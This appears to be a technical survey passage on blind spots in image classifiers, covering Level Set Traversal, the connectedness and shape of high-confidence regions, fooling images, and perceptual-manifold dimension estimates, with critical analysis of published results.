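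The size of the correction hardly matters as long as it is not zero. Lowering the cap tenfold, to 0.0002, left the RMSE at 0.007, and raising it tenfold left it at 0.008. With ε = 0 the result changed completely:

| Cap on the correction, ε | RMSE | ℓ∞ | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.093 | 0.234 | 0.147 |

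An unhindered walk reaches an RMSE of 0.093 after about 140 steps, when roughly a quarter of the source remains. Without the correction, small losses of confidence probably accumulate until line 7 ends the walk. Moving at right angles to the gradient, the idea that gave the method its name, therefore takes the image only part of the way. To produce an image that looks like the target, the walk also needs small steps along the gradient, as in an adversarial attack.

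Although these steps look small, they can substantially change the network's output. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 and made it predict a chosen wrong class for about 63% of pictures without changing any pixel value by more than 0.002. A single Level Set Traversal correction at the default cap is as large as that entire attack, and the method can apply one at each of its 400 steps.

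### Is the result just an adversarial example?

All this strengthens the objection that, for the normal ResNet-50, the final picture is an ordinary adversarial example of the terrier photograph, and that the long path from the goose image is a roundabout way of making one.

Level Set Traversal is also an inefficient way to make an adversarial example. Its final picture has an RMSE of 0.008 from the target, which corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.1. The 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues also starts far from the picture under attack and follows a boundary towards it, using gradients. For ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance it needed was 0.40 to reach a chosen class and 0.13 to reach any wrong class. Part of the gap arises because the unfinished cross-fade alone would leave a distance of about 2.7, and because Level Set Traversal requires nearly the source's full confidence, while the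 attack requires only a tie with the original class. The objection would still be right if only the final picture mattered.

Balasubramanian and colleagues answered this question by examining the images between the two ends. They considered two kinds of targeted attack, one that maximises confidence in the chosen class and one that makes the activations in a late layer match those of a picture from that class. In the running example, such an attack slightly alters a terrier photograph until the network labels it "goose". They then drew a straight line through image space from the altered terrier to a real goose photograph and measured the confidence in "goose" along the way.

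Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, the median confidence was high at both ends and fell to almost zero in between. For individual pairs, the drop was often sharp and erratic. But the median stayed close to 1 along the entire straight line from a source photograph to its blind-spot image.

A little algebra shows what separates the two cases. Write the blind-spot image as t + r, where r is the faint difference from the target, and the ordinary adversarial example as t + r′. A picture a fraction α of the way along each line is then

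(1 − α)s + αt + αr  or  (1 − α)s + αt + αr′

Both lines follow the same cross-fade from goose to terrier and differ only in the faint pattern added on top, which fades in with the terrier. Halfway along, each image is an even blend of the two animals with its pattern at half strength, and the classifier's confidence in "goose" is still near 1 with pattern r but not with r′.

As the goose photograph fades into the terrier, one fixed pattern offsets the terrier's effect at every stage, so the goose photograph and the terrier look-alike belong to one connected region of high confidence. No single adversarial example can establish this. An attack that targets only the final picture gives no reason to expect such a connection and, for most of the 1,000 pairs, did not produce a pattern that worked throughout the fade.

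The final picture is still an adversarial example. Ordinary adversarial examples may also be connected to real members of their assigned class by paths of high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues write of the "disconnected nature" of standard attacks, but they tested only straight lines, and a curved path could stay at high confidence by going around the gap. Level Set Traversal is a method for finding curved paths, so using an ordinary adversarial example as the walk's target would test this directly.

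The comparison is also uneven because Level Set Traversal computes its corrections at hundreds of mixtures of the two photographs, while the ordinary attacks optimise a single image at one end. Balasubramanian and colleagues credit the smoothing of those corrections for the method's outputs often connecting to the source in a straight line. An attack designed to keep the confidence high at several values of α might do just as well. For a linear score the two methods cannot differ, since every point between the source and the target's smallest adversarial example has the source's score. The collapse in ResNet-50 comes from the network's non-linearity and from the attack optimising only the endpoint.

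The network does respond to the terrier, since its confidence in "goose" for the unaltered terrier photograph is 0. Confidence stays constant along the blind-spot path because the effects of the terrier and the pattern cancel. In a linear classifier, this is equivalent to being insensitive to the change, because only the sum of the effects reaches the score. In a deep network, constant confidence does not necessarily mean insensitivity, because two images can give the same confidence while producing quite different activations in the intermediate layers.

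### What the method needs

Level Set Traversal needs informative gradients. Line 3 divides by the squared length of the gradient, so it fails if rounding has made the gradient exactly zero, which can happen when the confidence is extremely close to 1. Some defences against adversarial attacks also make gradients uninformative, deliberately or by accident, which is called gradient masking.

Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network with softened softmax outputs and then removes the softening, which multiplies the logits by a large factor and pushes the probabilities to 0 or 1. A one-step gradient attack then fails. But when Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on such a network for handwritten digits, it found adversarial examples almost as close to the original images as those for the undefended network, with a median squared change per pixel of 0.0042 against 0.0036.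 A gradient-based walk that gets stuck is therefore poor evidence that a network has no blind spots.

For networks with random or non-differentiable parts, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest two remedies from the literature on adversarial attacks. One averages the gradient over many random draws, and the other replaces the non-differentiable part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Both usually need many more steps.

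Computing time is also an obstacle to the most natural defence, which would be to train networks on blind-spot images, as adversarial training does with ordinary adversarial examples. This requires new images throughout training, because old ones become less effective as the network changes. At the default settings, producing one blind-spot image for each of a million training pictures would take about twelve days on the graphics card used for the timings. With η = 0.04 and 100 steps, it would take about three days, and the next pass through the data would take as long again.

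Adversarial training often uses ten steps or fewer. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that the image is still visibly different from the target after ten steps, as the cross-fade implies, since about 90% of the distance remains at η = 0.01. Each step would have to cover a third of the remaining distance to get as close in ten steps as the default does in 400, which is far beyond the largest setting they tested.

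## The shape of the high-confidence region around an image

A straight line from a source photograph to its blind-spot image passes through very little of the 150,528-dimensional image space. Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured confidence on two-dimensional slices to learn how much of the surrounding space shares the source's high confidence. Other researchers have tested whether all the images with a given label form one connected region, and whether that region has holes.

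### Convex, star-like and connected sets

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid ball is convex, but a starfish is not, because a straight line between the tips of two arms leaves its body. The straight line between two images is a cross-fade from one to the other, so a convex region of images contains every cross-fade between its members.

A set is star-like if it has a centre that can be joined to every other point by a straight line inside the set. A starfish is star-like, with the middle of its body as the centre. A horseshoe is not, but it is path-connected, which means that any two of its points can be joined by a possibly curved path inside the set.

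A set is simply connected if it is path-connected and every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. A horseshoe is simply connected, but a flat ring is not, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without crossing the hole. Every convex set is star-like, and every star-like set is simply connected, since any loop can shrink to the centre along straight lines.

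### Confidence along lines and across triangles

Balasubramanian and colleagues made five blind-spot images for each of about 1,000 source photographs from ImageNet, using five targets from other classes. They measured the confidence in the source's class along the straight line from the source to each blind-spot image. They then formed the ten triangles that have the source at one corner and two of its blind-spot images at the others.

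Each point in a triangle is a mixture of the three corner images, with weights that add up to 1. The centre could be an even blend of a goose, an altered terrier and an altered meerkat. The researchers took 66 evenly spaced points per triangle, which matches a grid with weights in steps of 0.1, since 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66.

| Model | Source confidence | Average along lines | Average over triangles | Share of triangle at most 0.1 below source | Share at most 0.3 below source |
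|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% | 54% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% | 88% |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% | 73% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% | 76% |

For two of the models, the lines are more confident on average than the source itself, which Level Set Traversal permits.

In the normal ResNet-50, confidence is much lower between the lines than on them. On a grid of this kind, 21 of the 66 points lie on the two lines from the source. If those points average 0.96, the other 45 average about 0.37. Confidence also drops abruptly, so at most points the network is either nearly certain of "goose" or assigns it little probability. Only 3% of the triangle has a confidence between 0.1 and 0.3 below the source's, and the 46% with even lower confidence averages at most about 0.2.

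The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 source images and nine fixed targets, one from each of the other classes. The normally trained WideResNet had an average confidence of 0.985 along the lines and 0.857 over the triangles, a much smaller drop than on ImageNet. In three adversarially trained networks, average confidence was slightly higher over the triangles (0.785 to 0.888) than along the lines (0.770 to 0.878).

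### A star inside the region

A convex region that contains the three corners of a triangle must contain the whole triangle. For the normal ResNet-50, all three corners typically have a confidence of at least 0.79, because the algorithm lets confidence drop by at most 0.2. But nearly half of the average triangle has a confidence below 0.69. One such triangle is enough to show that the set of pictures with a "goose" confidence of at least 0.79 is not convex.

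Because confidence stays high along the lines and drops between them, Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the region to a star, with the source image in the middle and a blind-spot image at the tip of each arm. When they extended a line even slightly past the blind-spot image, confidence fell rapidly.

A little algebra suggests why there are gaps between the arms. Write two blind-spot images as t₁ + r₁ and t₂ + r₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the target photographs and r₁ and r₂ the faint patterns that keep the confidence up. Halfway between them lies the picture

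(t₁ + t₂)/2 + (r₁ + r₂)/2

If the targets are a terrier and a meerkat, this is a blend of those two animals with each pattern at half strength. The algorithm optimised r₁ for mixtures of goose and terrier and r₂ for mixtures of goose and meerkat. It optimised neither for mixtures of terrier and meerkat, so there is no particular reason for their average to work there. If the score were linear, the average would work anyway, because all three corners would have the same score and so would every mixture of them. The gaps therefore come from the network's non-linearity.

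Proving that a region is star-like is much harder than proving that it is not convex. The straight line from the centre to every member of the region must stay inside it, and five targets test only five members. Any set of line segments from a common point is star-like, so the measurements show that the region contains a star-like set, not that the whole region is star-like. Balasubramanian and colleagues claim only a star-like "substructure", which they add may have as many arms as there are images in all other classes. Their targets were random, so this is a reasonable guess about typical images, but the average confidence could still be 0.96 if a few arms left the region partway.

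Their results also rule out the source photograph as the centre of the entire region. The region includes ordinary adversarial examples that the network confidently labels "goose", but confidence typically collapses along the straight lines between them and real goose photographs. Some other image might be a centre for the whole region, but it would have to be unusual.

The number of arms affects how hard they are to remove. If the goose region extended only towards terriers, extra training on geese and terriers might shrink that arm. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical when the region has arms towards arbitrary pictures of every other class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the training would have to cover 499,500 pairs.

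Triangles are also a very small sample of the possible shapes. A grid with the same spacing over mixtures of the source and all five blind-spot images would have 3,003 points per source, which is still manageable. With ten blind-spot images, the grid would have 184,756 points per source.

### Comparing triangles at equal distances

The triangle average for ResNet-50 is 0.83 with adversarial training and 0.56 without it, even though the adversarially trained network is less confident about the source. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse. However, the two networks' triangles have different corners. The walk ended about four times as far from the target in the adversarially trained network, and triangle confidence depends heavily on where the walk ends. Tests on 500 pictures with the normal ResNet-50 show how heavily:

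| Steps | RMSE from target | LPIPS from target | Average along lines | Average over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.288 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.985 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.960 | 0.56 |

After 100 steps, about 37% of the goose photograph remains in each blind-spot corner, so every mixture in the triangle is at least 37% goose. After 400 steps, the corners contain about 2%. The longer walk adds a strip along the edge opposite the source, where the goose has almost disappeared. If the faint patterns stayed the same, the triangle after 200 steps would cover about 78% of the triangle after 400. An average confidence of about 0.08 in the remaining 22% would then account for the drop in the triangle's average confidence from 0.70 to 0.56.

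A fairer comparison uses corners at similar distances from their targets. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 ended at an RMSE of 0.029, which lies between the normal network's values at 200 and 300 steps. In that range, the normal network's triangle average is between 0.61 and 0.70. By LPIPS, the closest match is the normal network's 200-step run (0.064, against 0.057 for the adversarially trained network), which has a triangle average of 0.70. The gap of 0.27 between the two networks' triangle averages therefore shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.22.

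The remaining gap is large compared with the sampling error, but its cause is uncertain because even these corners are not equivalent. The largest difference in any pixel value between a corner and its target averages 0.746 for the adversarially trained network and 0.133 for the normal network after 200 steps. These differences probably also have different causes. In the shortened walk, most of the difference is the goose photograph, which has not finished fading out. In the full walk of the adversarially trained network, the fade is nearly complete, so most of the difference must come from the gradient terms. Gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to resemble visible features of the class, so some of the network's extra confidence may be a response to real traces of a goose.

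DeiT-S shows the opposite pattern, with a triangle average of 0.68 after normal training and 0.59 after adversarial training, although the adversarially trained network's walk stopped further from the target, which should have raised its average. At nearly equal confidence thresholds, the normal network also has the larger share of the triangle above the threshold, 67% (at 0.75) against 20% (at 0.76). Balasubramanian and colleagues note that the adversarially trained network has the larger share within 0.3 of the source's confidence, 76% against 73%. But its source confidence is lower, so points need a confidence of only 0.46 to count, compared with 0.55 for the normal network.

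The CIFAR-10 results are inconclusive because the adversarially trained networks' blind-spot images were more than five times as far from their targets as the normal network's, and the researchers ran the shortened walks only on ImageNet. On ImageNet, stopping at a comparable distance was enough to raise the normal network's triangle average to 0.91. The triangle measurements therefore support the researchers' conclusion for one of the two ImageNet architectures.

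### Paths between images with the same label

Blind-spot images are connected to their source image by construction, so they don't show whether all the images that a network gives one label form a single connected region or many separate ones.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, were the first to test this experimentally on deep image classifiers. The 2017 preprint, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, describes their algorithm for finding paths. The algorithm first checks the straight line between two images with the same predicted label. If the label changes anywhere along the line, the algorithm takes the midpoint and, if its label is different, makes the smallest change that gives it the shared label. It then repeats the procedure between this point and each of the two images, producing a chain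 of straight segments.

The experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, and three sets of 1,000 image pairs. In the first set, both images were ordinary photographs with the same predicted label. In the second, one image was an adversarial example made from a photograph of a different class. In the third, one was random noise that the researchers had altered until the network gave it the same label as the other image. The algorithm found a nearly straight path between the images in every pair.

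The goose region is relevant to under-sensitivity because it extends without a break from real photographs to pictures of other objects and to noise. Connectedness alone is not a defect, since a flawless classifier might also have a connected goose region. The adversarial pairs also help to answer the question that straight lines left open. Ordinary adversarial examples can be connected to real members of their assigned class, at least by label, if the path is allowed to bend.

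Fawzi and colleagues also found that these regions are not convex. A random mixture of two photographs with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. Confidence behaves similarly in the ImageNet triangles.

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, repeated the test on a small scale, with a ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10 and 25 pairs of pictures from the same class. A straight line was enough for 19 pairs, and a curved path joined the other six. They found the curved paths by placing a chain of points between the two pictures, treating the points as if springs connected them, and moving the chain until its highest loss was as low as possible. They also looked for paths between the pictures' activations inside the network. At the first hidden layer, 14 pairs had a straight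 path. At the last layer, all 25 did, because the logits are linear functions of those activations, so the activations that give one class the highest logit form a convex set.

### Paths that keep the confidence high

A classifier can assign the same label to every image along a path while its confidence drops far below one half. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter condition. It borrows the idea of mode connectivity from research on network weights, where low-loss paths often connect different trained versions of a network, but keeps the weights fixed and varies the image instead.

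They required the loss, −ln p, to stay below 0.001 along the whole path, which keeps the confidence p above 0.999. They started with pairs of real photographs that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classified with a loss of around 0.0001 or lower. They sampled 1,000 points on the straight line between each pair, took the point with the highest loss and reduced its loss by moving it at right angles to the line. The altered image was almost indistinguishable from the original blend of the two photographs. Replacing the straight line with two segments through the new point was usually enough to keep the loss below 0.001, and repeating the procedure on the segments could fix any places where it was still too high. Similar experiments worked for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and for three smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10.

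Vrabel and colleagues then altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet confidently labelled it "golf ball", and looked for a path from the altered image to a photograph of a real golf ball. After one round of the procedure, the loss on both segments of the path was still far above the limit, but further rounds brought it down. So an adversarial example can belong to the same connected high-confidence region as real photographs of its assigned class, though the path to it has more bends.

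To measure this difference, they compared losses on straight lines for 5,000 pairs of real photographs and 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial example:

| Measure | Two real photographs, median | Real photograph and adversarial example, median |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss on the line | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Rise above the worse endpoint | 0.47 | 5.30 |

The rise is the more informative measure because many photographs in this larger sample already had a considerable loss. A rise of 0.47 means the confidence falls to about 63% of its value at the less confident end, and a rise of 5.30 means it falls to one two-hundredth of that value. The near-zero confidence that Balasubramanian and colleagues found between ordinary adversarial examples and real photographs is consistent with these results.

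Blind-spot images are an exception, because their median confidence stays close to 1 along the whole straight line to the source image. Confidence seems to hold up better on this line than on the lines between many pairs of real photographs of the same class. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different networks and chose their photographs differently. But the result is what we might expect, given the corrections that Level Set Traversal makes along the way.

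### Filling loops

A connected region can still have holes. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested for holes by building closed loops of images with the same label and trying to fill each loop with a surface on which the label never changes.

They took four pictures that a network gives the same label and used the path search of Fawzi and colleagues to join them in a loop. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface of pictures that all had that label. The surface started as a blend of the four corner pictures, and they checked the labels on a grid. Where a check failed, they split the patch into four smaller ones and moved any new mesh points with the wrong label back into the region. A patch was finished when all its grid points had the right label, or when its four corners had the right label and were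 within half a brightness step of each other, measured as a weighted average over the picture. If any patches were unfinished after 14 rounds of splitting, they counted the loop as unresolved.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 loops, one per label, on each of the six ImageNet networks, which included ResNet-50 and two transformers. They filled all 6,000 loops with surfaces, most of which had to be split into smaller patches. In ResNet-50, the initial blend was good enough for only 15.9% of the loops, and the average surface ended up with more than 15,000 patches. No surface needed more than 10 rounds of splitting.

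To check that the method could detect holes, the researchers also tried it on an artificial region with a known hole. A loop around the hole remained unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness step, the resolution of the test. The method missed holes with a radius of a quarter step or less. It can also overlook small errors inside finished patches. When the researchers resampled two finished surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label.

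These results concern only the label. A surface may keep the label "goose" while the confidence falls to 0.3, so a filled loop does not show that the region above 0.9 is free of holes. The surfaces may also pass through arrays with values darker than black or brighter than white, which are not valid pictures, and a surface that did so could bypass a hole in the space of valid pictures without revealing it.

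### What high dimension explains and what training adds

Vrabel and colleagues found connected inputs even in a ResNet-18 with random weights. Starting from noise, they produced two inputs that the network confidently assigned to the same class, and joined them by a path of four straight segments along which the loss stayed below 0.001. Based on percolation theory, they suspect that connectedness is mainly a consequence of high dimension.

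If each square in a large grid is black with probability p, independently of the others, the black squares form scattered clumps when p is small. Above a threshold of about 0.59, one huge cluster extends across the grid. In more dimensions each cell has more neighbours, so the threshold is lower, and in d dimensions it is roughly proportional to 1/d.

Vrabel and colleagues divide the space of inputs into cubes so small that the network's output hardly changes within one, and colour each cube by its output. If the colours were independent and each had probability p, the chance that a cube lies outside the huge cluster of its colour would shrink like exp(−pd), where d is the input dimension. For p = 0.001 and d = 150,528, that is about 10⁻⁶⁵. They conjecture that in a randomly initialised network, almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected when the dimension is high enough.

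The argument's weak point is its assumption that the cubes' colours are independent. If the output hardly changes within a cube, it cannot change much between neighbouring cubes either, so their colours depend strongly on each other. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge this and call their argument a proof sketch. They expect the dependence to help, because similar outputs in neighbouring cubes should make connections more likely.

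That does not hold for every function. Suppose a classifier's confidence depends only on average brightness, and is high for very dark and very bright pictures but low in between. Neighbouring pictures have almost the same confidence, yet every path from a dark picture to a bright one passes through medium brightness, where confidence is low. The high-confidence region therefore has two separate pieces in any number of dimensions. If the conjecture is true, it must depend on some property of random networks as well as on the dimension.

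Swaminathan and Akgün similarly point out that high dimension alone does not rule out holes that prevent loops from being filled. In three dimensions, a loop around an infinitely long pole cannot shrink to a point without crossing the pole. In d dimensions, a flat obstacle with d − 2 dimensions has the same effect.

Some architectures guarantee that decision regions are connected. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) discusses a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues on networks whose layers are no wider than the input. All the decision regions of such a network are connected if its activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. When every layer is invertible, this is because each region is convex at the last layer, and mapping it back through the layers can bend it but not split it. The theorem does not cover ResNet-50, whose ReLUs are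 flat for negative inputs and whose first layer is wider than its input.

Training seems to make the connections simpler. When Vrabel and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 through training, the average barrier on straight lines between synthetic inputs of the same class fell early and then levelled off, while the variation between pairs grew. They speculate that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs.

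The loop experiments are further evidence for this. Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. Before any repairs, about 82% of the surface had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the random ones.

However, a random, untrained network gave all 10,000 test pictures the same label, which left nothing to compare. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore subtracted each class's average logit before choosing the label, so that small deviations from the average decided the outcome. This adjustment created many more boundaries than the original network had, which may account for part of the difference. The 643 unresolved loops also do not prove that the random networks' regions have holes, because a finer mesh might have filled them.

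## Noise images that classifiers accept with high confidence

The region a network assigns to a class can also contain pictures with no recognisable content, such as the altered noise of Fawzi and colleagues and the noise that Grementieri and Fioresi made from digits. These pictures are the extreme case of under-sensitivity, because they contain nothing a person could use to name the object. Tramèr and colleagues exclude them from their definition, but a classifier that is 99% confident that an image of static shows a goose has still made a serious error.

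### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called these pictures fooling images and produced them with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm stores the picture that has received the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly picks a stored picture, changes it at random, and saves the new version for every class in which it beats the stored one. The researchers tried this on AlexNet and on LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

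When the random changes affected each pixel separately, the images looked like static. Within 200 generations, LeNet's median confidence in them was 99.99%. AlexNet's median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. A second version of the algorithm computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produces stripes, symmetries and repeated shapes. AlexNet's median confidence in these images reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises confidence fastest, also produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence.

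The regular patterns often contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". About 64% of the pictures evolved on one copy of AlexNet got the same label from a second copy that differed only in its random starting weights, so the pictures rely on features that both copies had learned. Many pictures repeated one feature many times, and deleting some of the repeats often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks respond to local features more than to the overall structure of an object.

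Retraining LeNet with an extra class for fooling images failed even after 15 rounds, as the evolutionary algorithm still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images made with the same pattern generator into the new class. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which would not help against fooling images made in another way.

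### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input, a ReLU network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as the input is multiplied by an ever larger number.

The proof relies on the regions into which ReLUs divide the input space. There are finitely many of them and each is convex, so a straight ray cannot leave a region and return to it later. The ray must therefore end up in one region and stay there. In that region every logit is linear, and the logit of class k along the ray is

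α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. With two classes, slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 and both constants zero, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. The theorem only requires that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region.

This overconfidence comes from the architecture and does not follow from high dimension alone. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, gives nearly equal confidence to every class when the input is far from those examples.

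As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, whereas the values in a picture lie between 0 and 1. They scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1 and pushed most values far above 1. When they clipped the scaled values to the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the pictures. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, so the network was confident about nearly white pictures with scattered darker specks. The overconfidence on valid pictures is therefore an experimental finding, not a consequence of the theorem.

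### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues try to measure the size of the set of pictures that a network accepts with high confidence. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all pictures, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9, or above 0.8 for ImageNet.

To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise. They take a gradient step that raises the confidence in the chosen class, clip pixel values to between 0 and 1, and repeat until the confidence passes the threshold. They do this up to a million times per class, starting from new noise each time.

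They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. The covariance matrix of the samples has one eigenvalue λ per dimension, which is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

For pictures with three values, variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3, so all three directions count in full. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. Variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

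| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, accepted noise | Participation ratio, photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions and has no fixed classes. Salvatore and colleagues therefore replaced confidence with the similarity CLIP computes between a picture and a text such as "a photo of a bedroom", and required it to be at least 0.6. As a control, they used the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The participation ratio was statistically the same for this text as for real descriptions, and all the samples looked like noise.

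The CLIP threshold of 0.6 is unusually strict. Photographs that fit a simple description typically have a similarity of about 0.3, and white noise has about 0.25, so the threshold excludes typical photographs of the thing described. Optimised noise can match a text far better than a real photograph does, which is a clear failure, but the set of images above 0.6 is not a measure of everything CLIP would label "bedroom".

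Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks and people are "exponentially misaligned". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject.

### From dimension to distance

They connect dimension to adversarial examples with a toy model, in which the perceptual manifold is a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

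(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the D − d dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them the picture and the ellipsoid's centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own d dimensions if the picture lies outside it.

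For D = 3,072 and a 10-dimensional ellipsoid with large axes, the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as between two random pictures (512). In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only about 11 for that case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

The ellipsoid must have long axes as well as many dimensions to come close to other pictures. With all 3,072 dimensions but R = 1, the formula gives a squared distance of about 468, not much less than for the 10-dimensional ellipsoid.

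### What the dimension estimate measures

In the strict mathematical sense, a perceptual manifold always has dimension D, the dimension of the input space, even for a perfect classifier, so there is no need to measure it. Confidence is a continuous function of the picture, so if one picture has confidence above 0.9, every sufficiently similar picture does too. The manifold therefore contains a small ball around each of its points, apart from the limits on pixel values.

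The set of all pictures that people would call "cat" also has full dimension, because someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a faint random change to every pixel. The participation ratio of 10 describes a collection of photographs, and adding invisible noise to them would hardly change it because the noise has so little variance. The ratio would presumably also be about 10 for photographs that the network confidently labels "cat". The table therefore compares optimised noise with photographs more than it compares a network's concept with a human one.

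The starting point of the sampling matters for the same reason. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is D, but the estimate from N samples is slightly lower, at about D / (1 + D/N). A million samples of unmodified noise would give 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the values that Salvatore and colleagues report for the two ordinary networks. If gradient ascent barely moved the samples, the estimate would be close to these values whatever the shape of the set.

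Several of the paper's own results suggest that the estimate mostly reflects the starting noise. For networks without adversarial training, the squared distance between the starting noise and the accepted picture is close to zero, while two random pictures are 512 apart on the same scale. The samples' eigenvalues cluster around 0.1, compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) for uniform noise, and their frequency spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. The gibberish text also gives the same result as a meaningful one.

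Two of the paper's checks do not test whether the samples represent the set. One applies a second estimator to the same samples, comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This estimator gives at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. The other check repeats the estimates with fewer samples, which only tests whether there are enough of them.

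A third check started the search from photographs of other classes instead of noise. The distance to the perceptual manifold was slightly smaller from photographs and varied across networks in the same way, which confirms that the closeness is not specific to noise. The researchers reported only distances for this test, so it does not change the dimension estimate.

The best evidence that the participation ratio also depends on the network comes from adversarially trained models, where the same procedure gave values as low as about 250. In those networks the samples had to move much further, which changed their structure. The ratio is therefore informative, but it may largely reflect how far the samples moved. If so, the correlation between dimension and distance is partly automatic, because samples that hardly move keep the high participation ratio of the noise.

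Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, two of the three researchers, had earlier estimated the dimension without using noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training picture from outside the target class and allowed it to change only within a randomly chosen flat subspace. They looked for the smallest subspace in which optimisation could raise the confidence in the target class to 50%. The reasoning comes from the geometry of flat sets, two of which generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line usually hits a plane but misses another line. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 random directions were enough for every class, which implies an effective dimension above 3,000.

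This answers the objection about the starting noise, but the measurement again depends on distance as well as dimension. Fort and colleagues explain that the effective dimension depends on how large the set looks from the starting picture, so a small set nearby can count as much as a large one far away. Adversarial examples are very close to the starting picture. The gradient's projection onto a random 50-dimensional subspace has about 13% of the gradient's length, so to first order an attack confined to that subspace needs a change about eight times larger than usual, which can still be modest. Fort and colleagues also found that the effective dimension rose with more training data and was associated with better resistance to noise and other corruptions, so a high value does not indicate a worse network.

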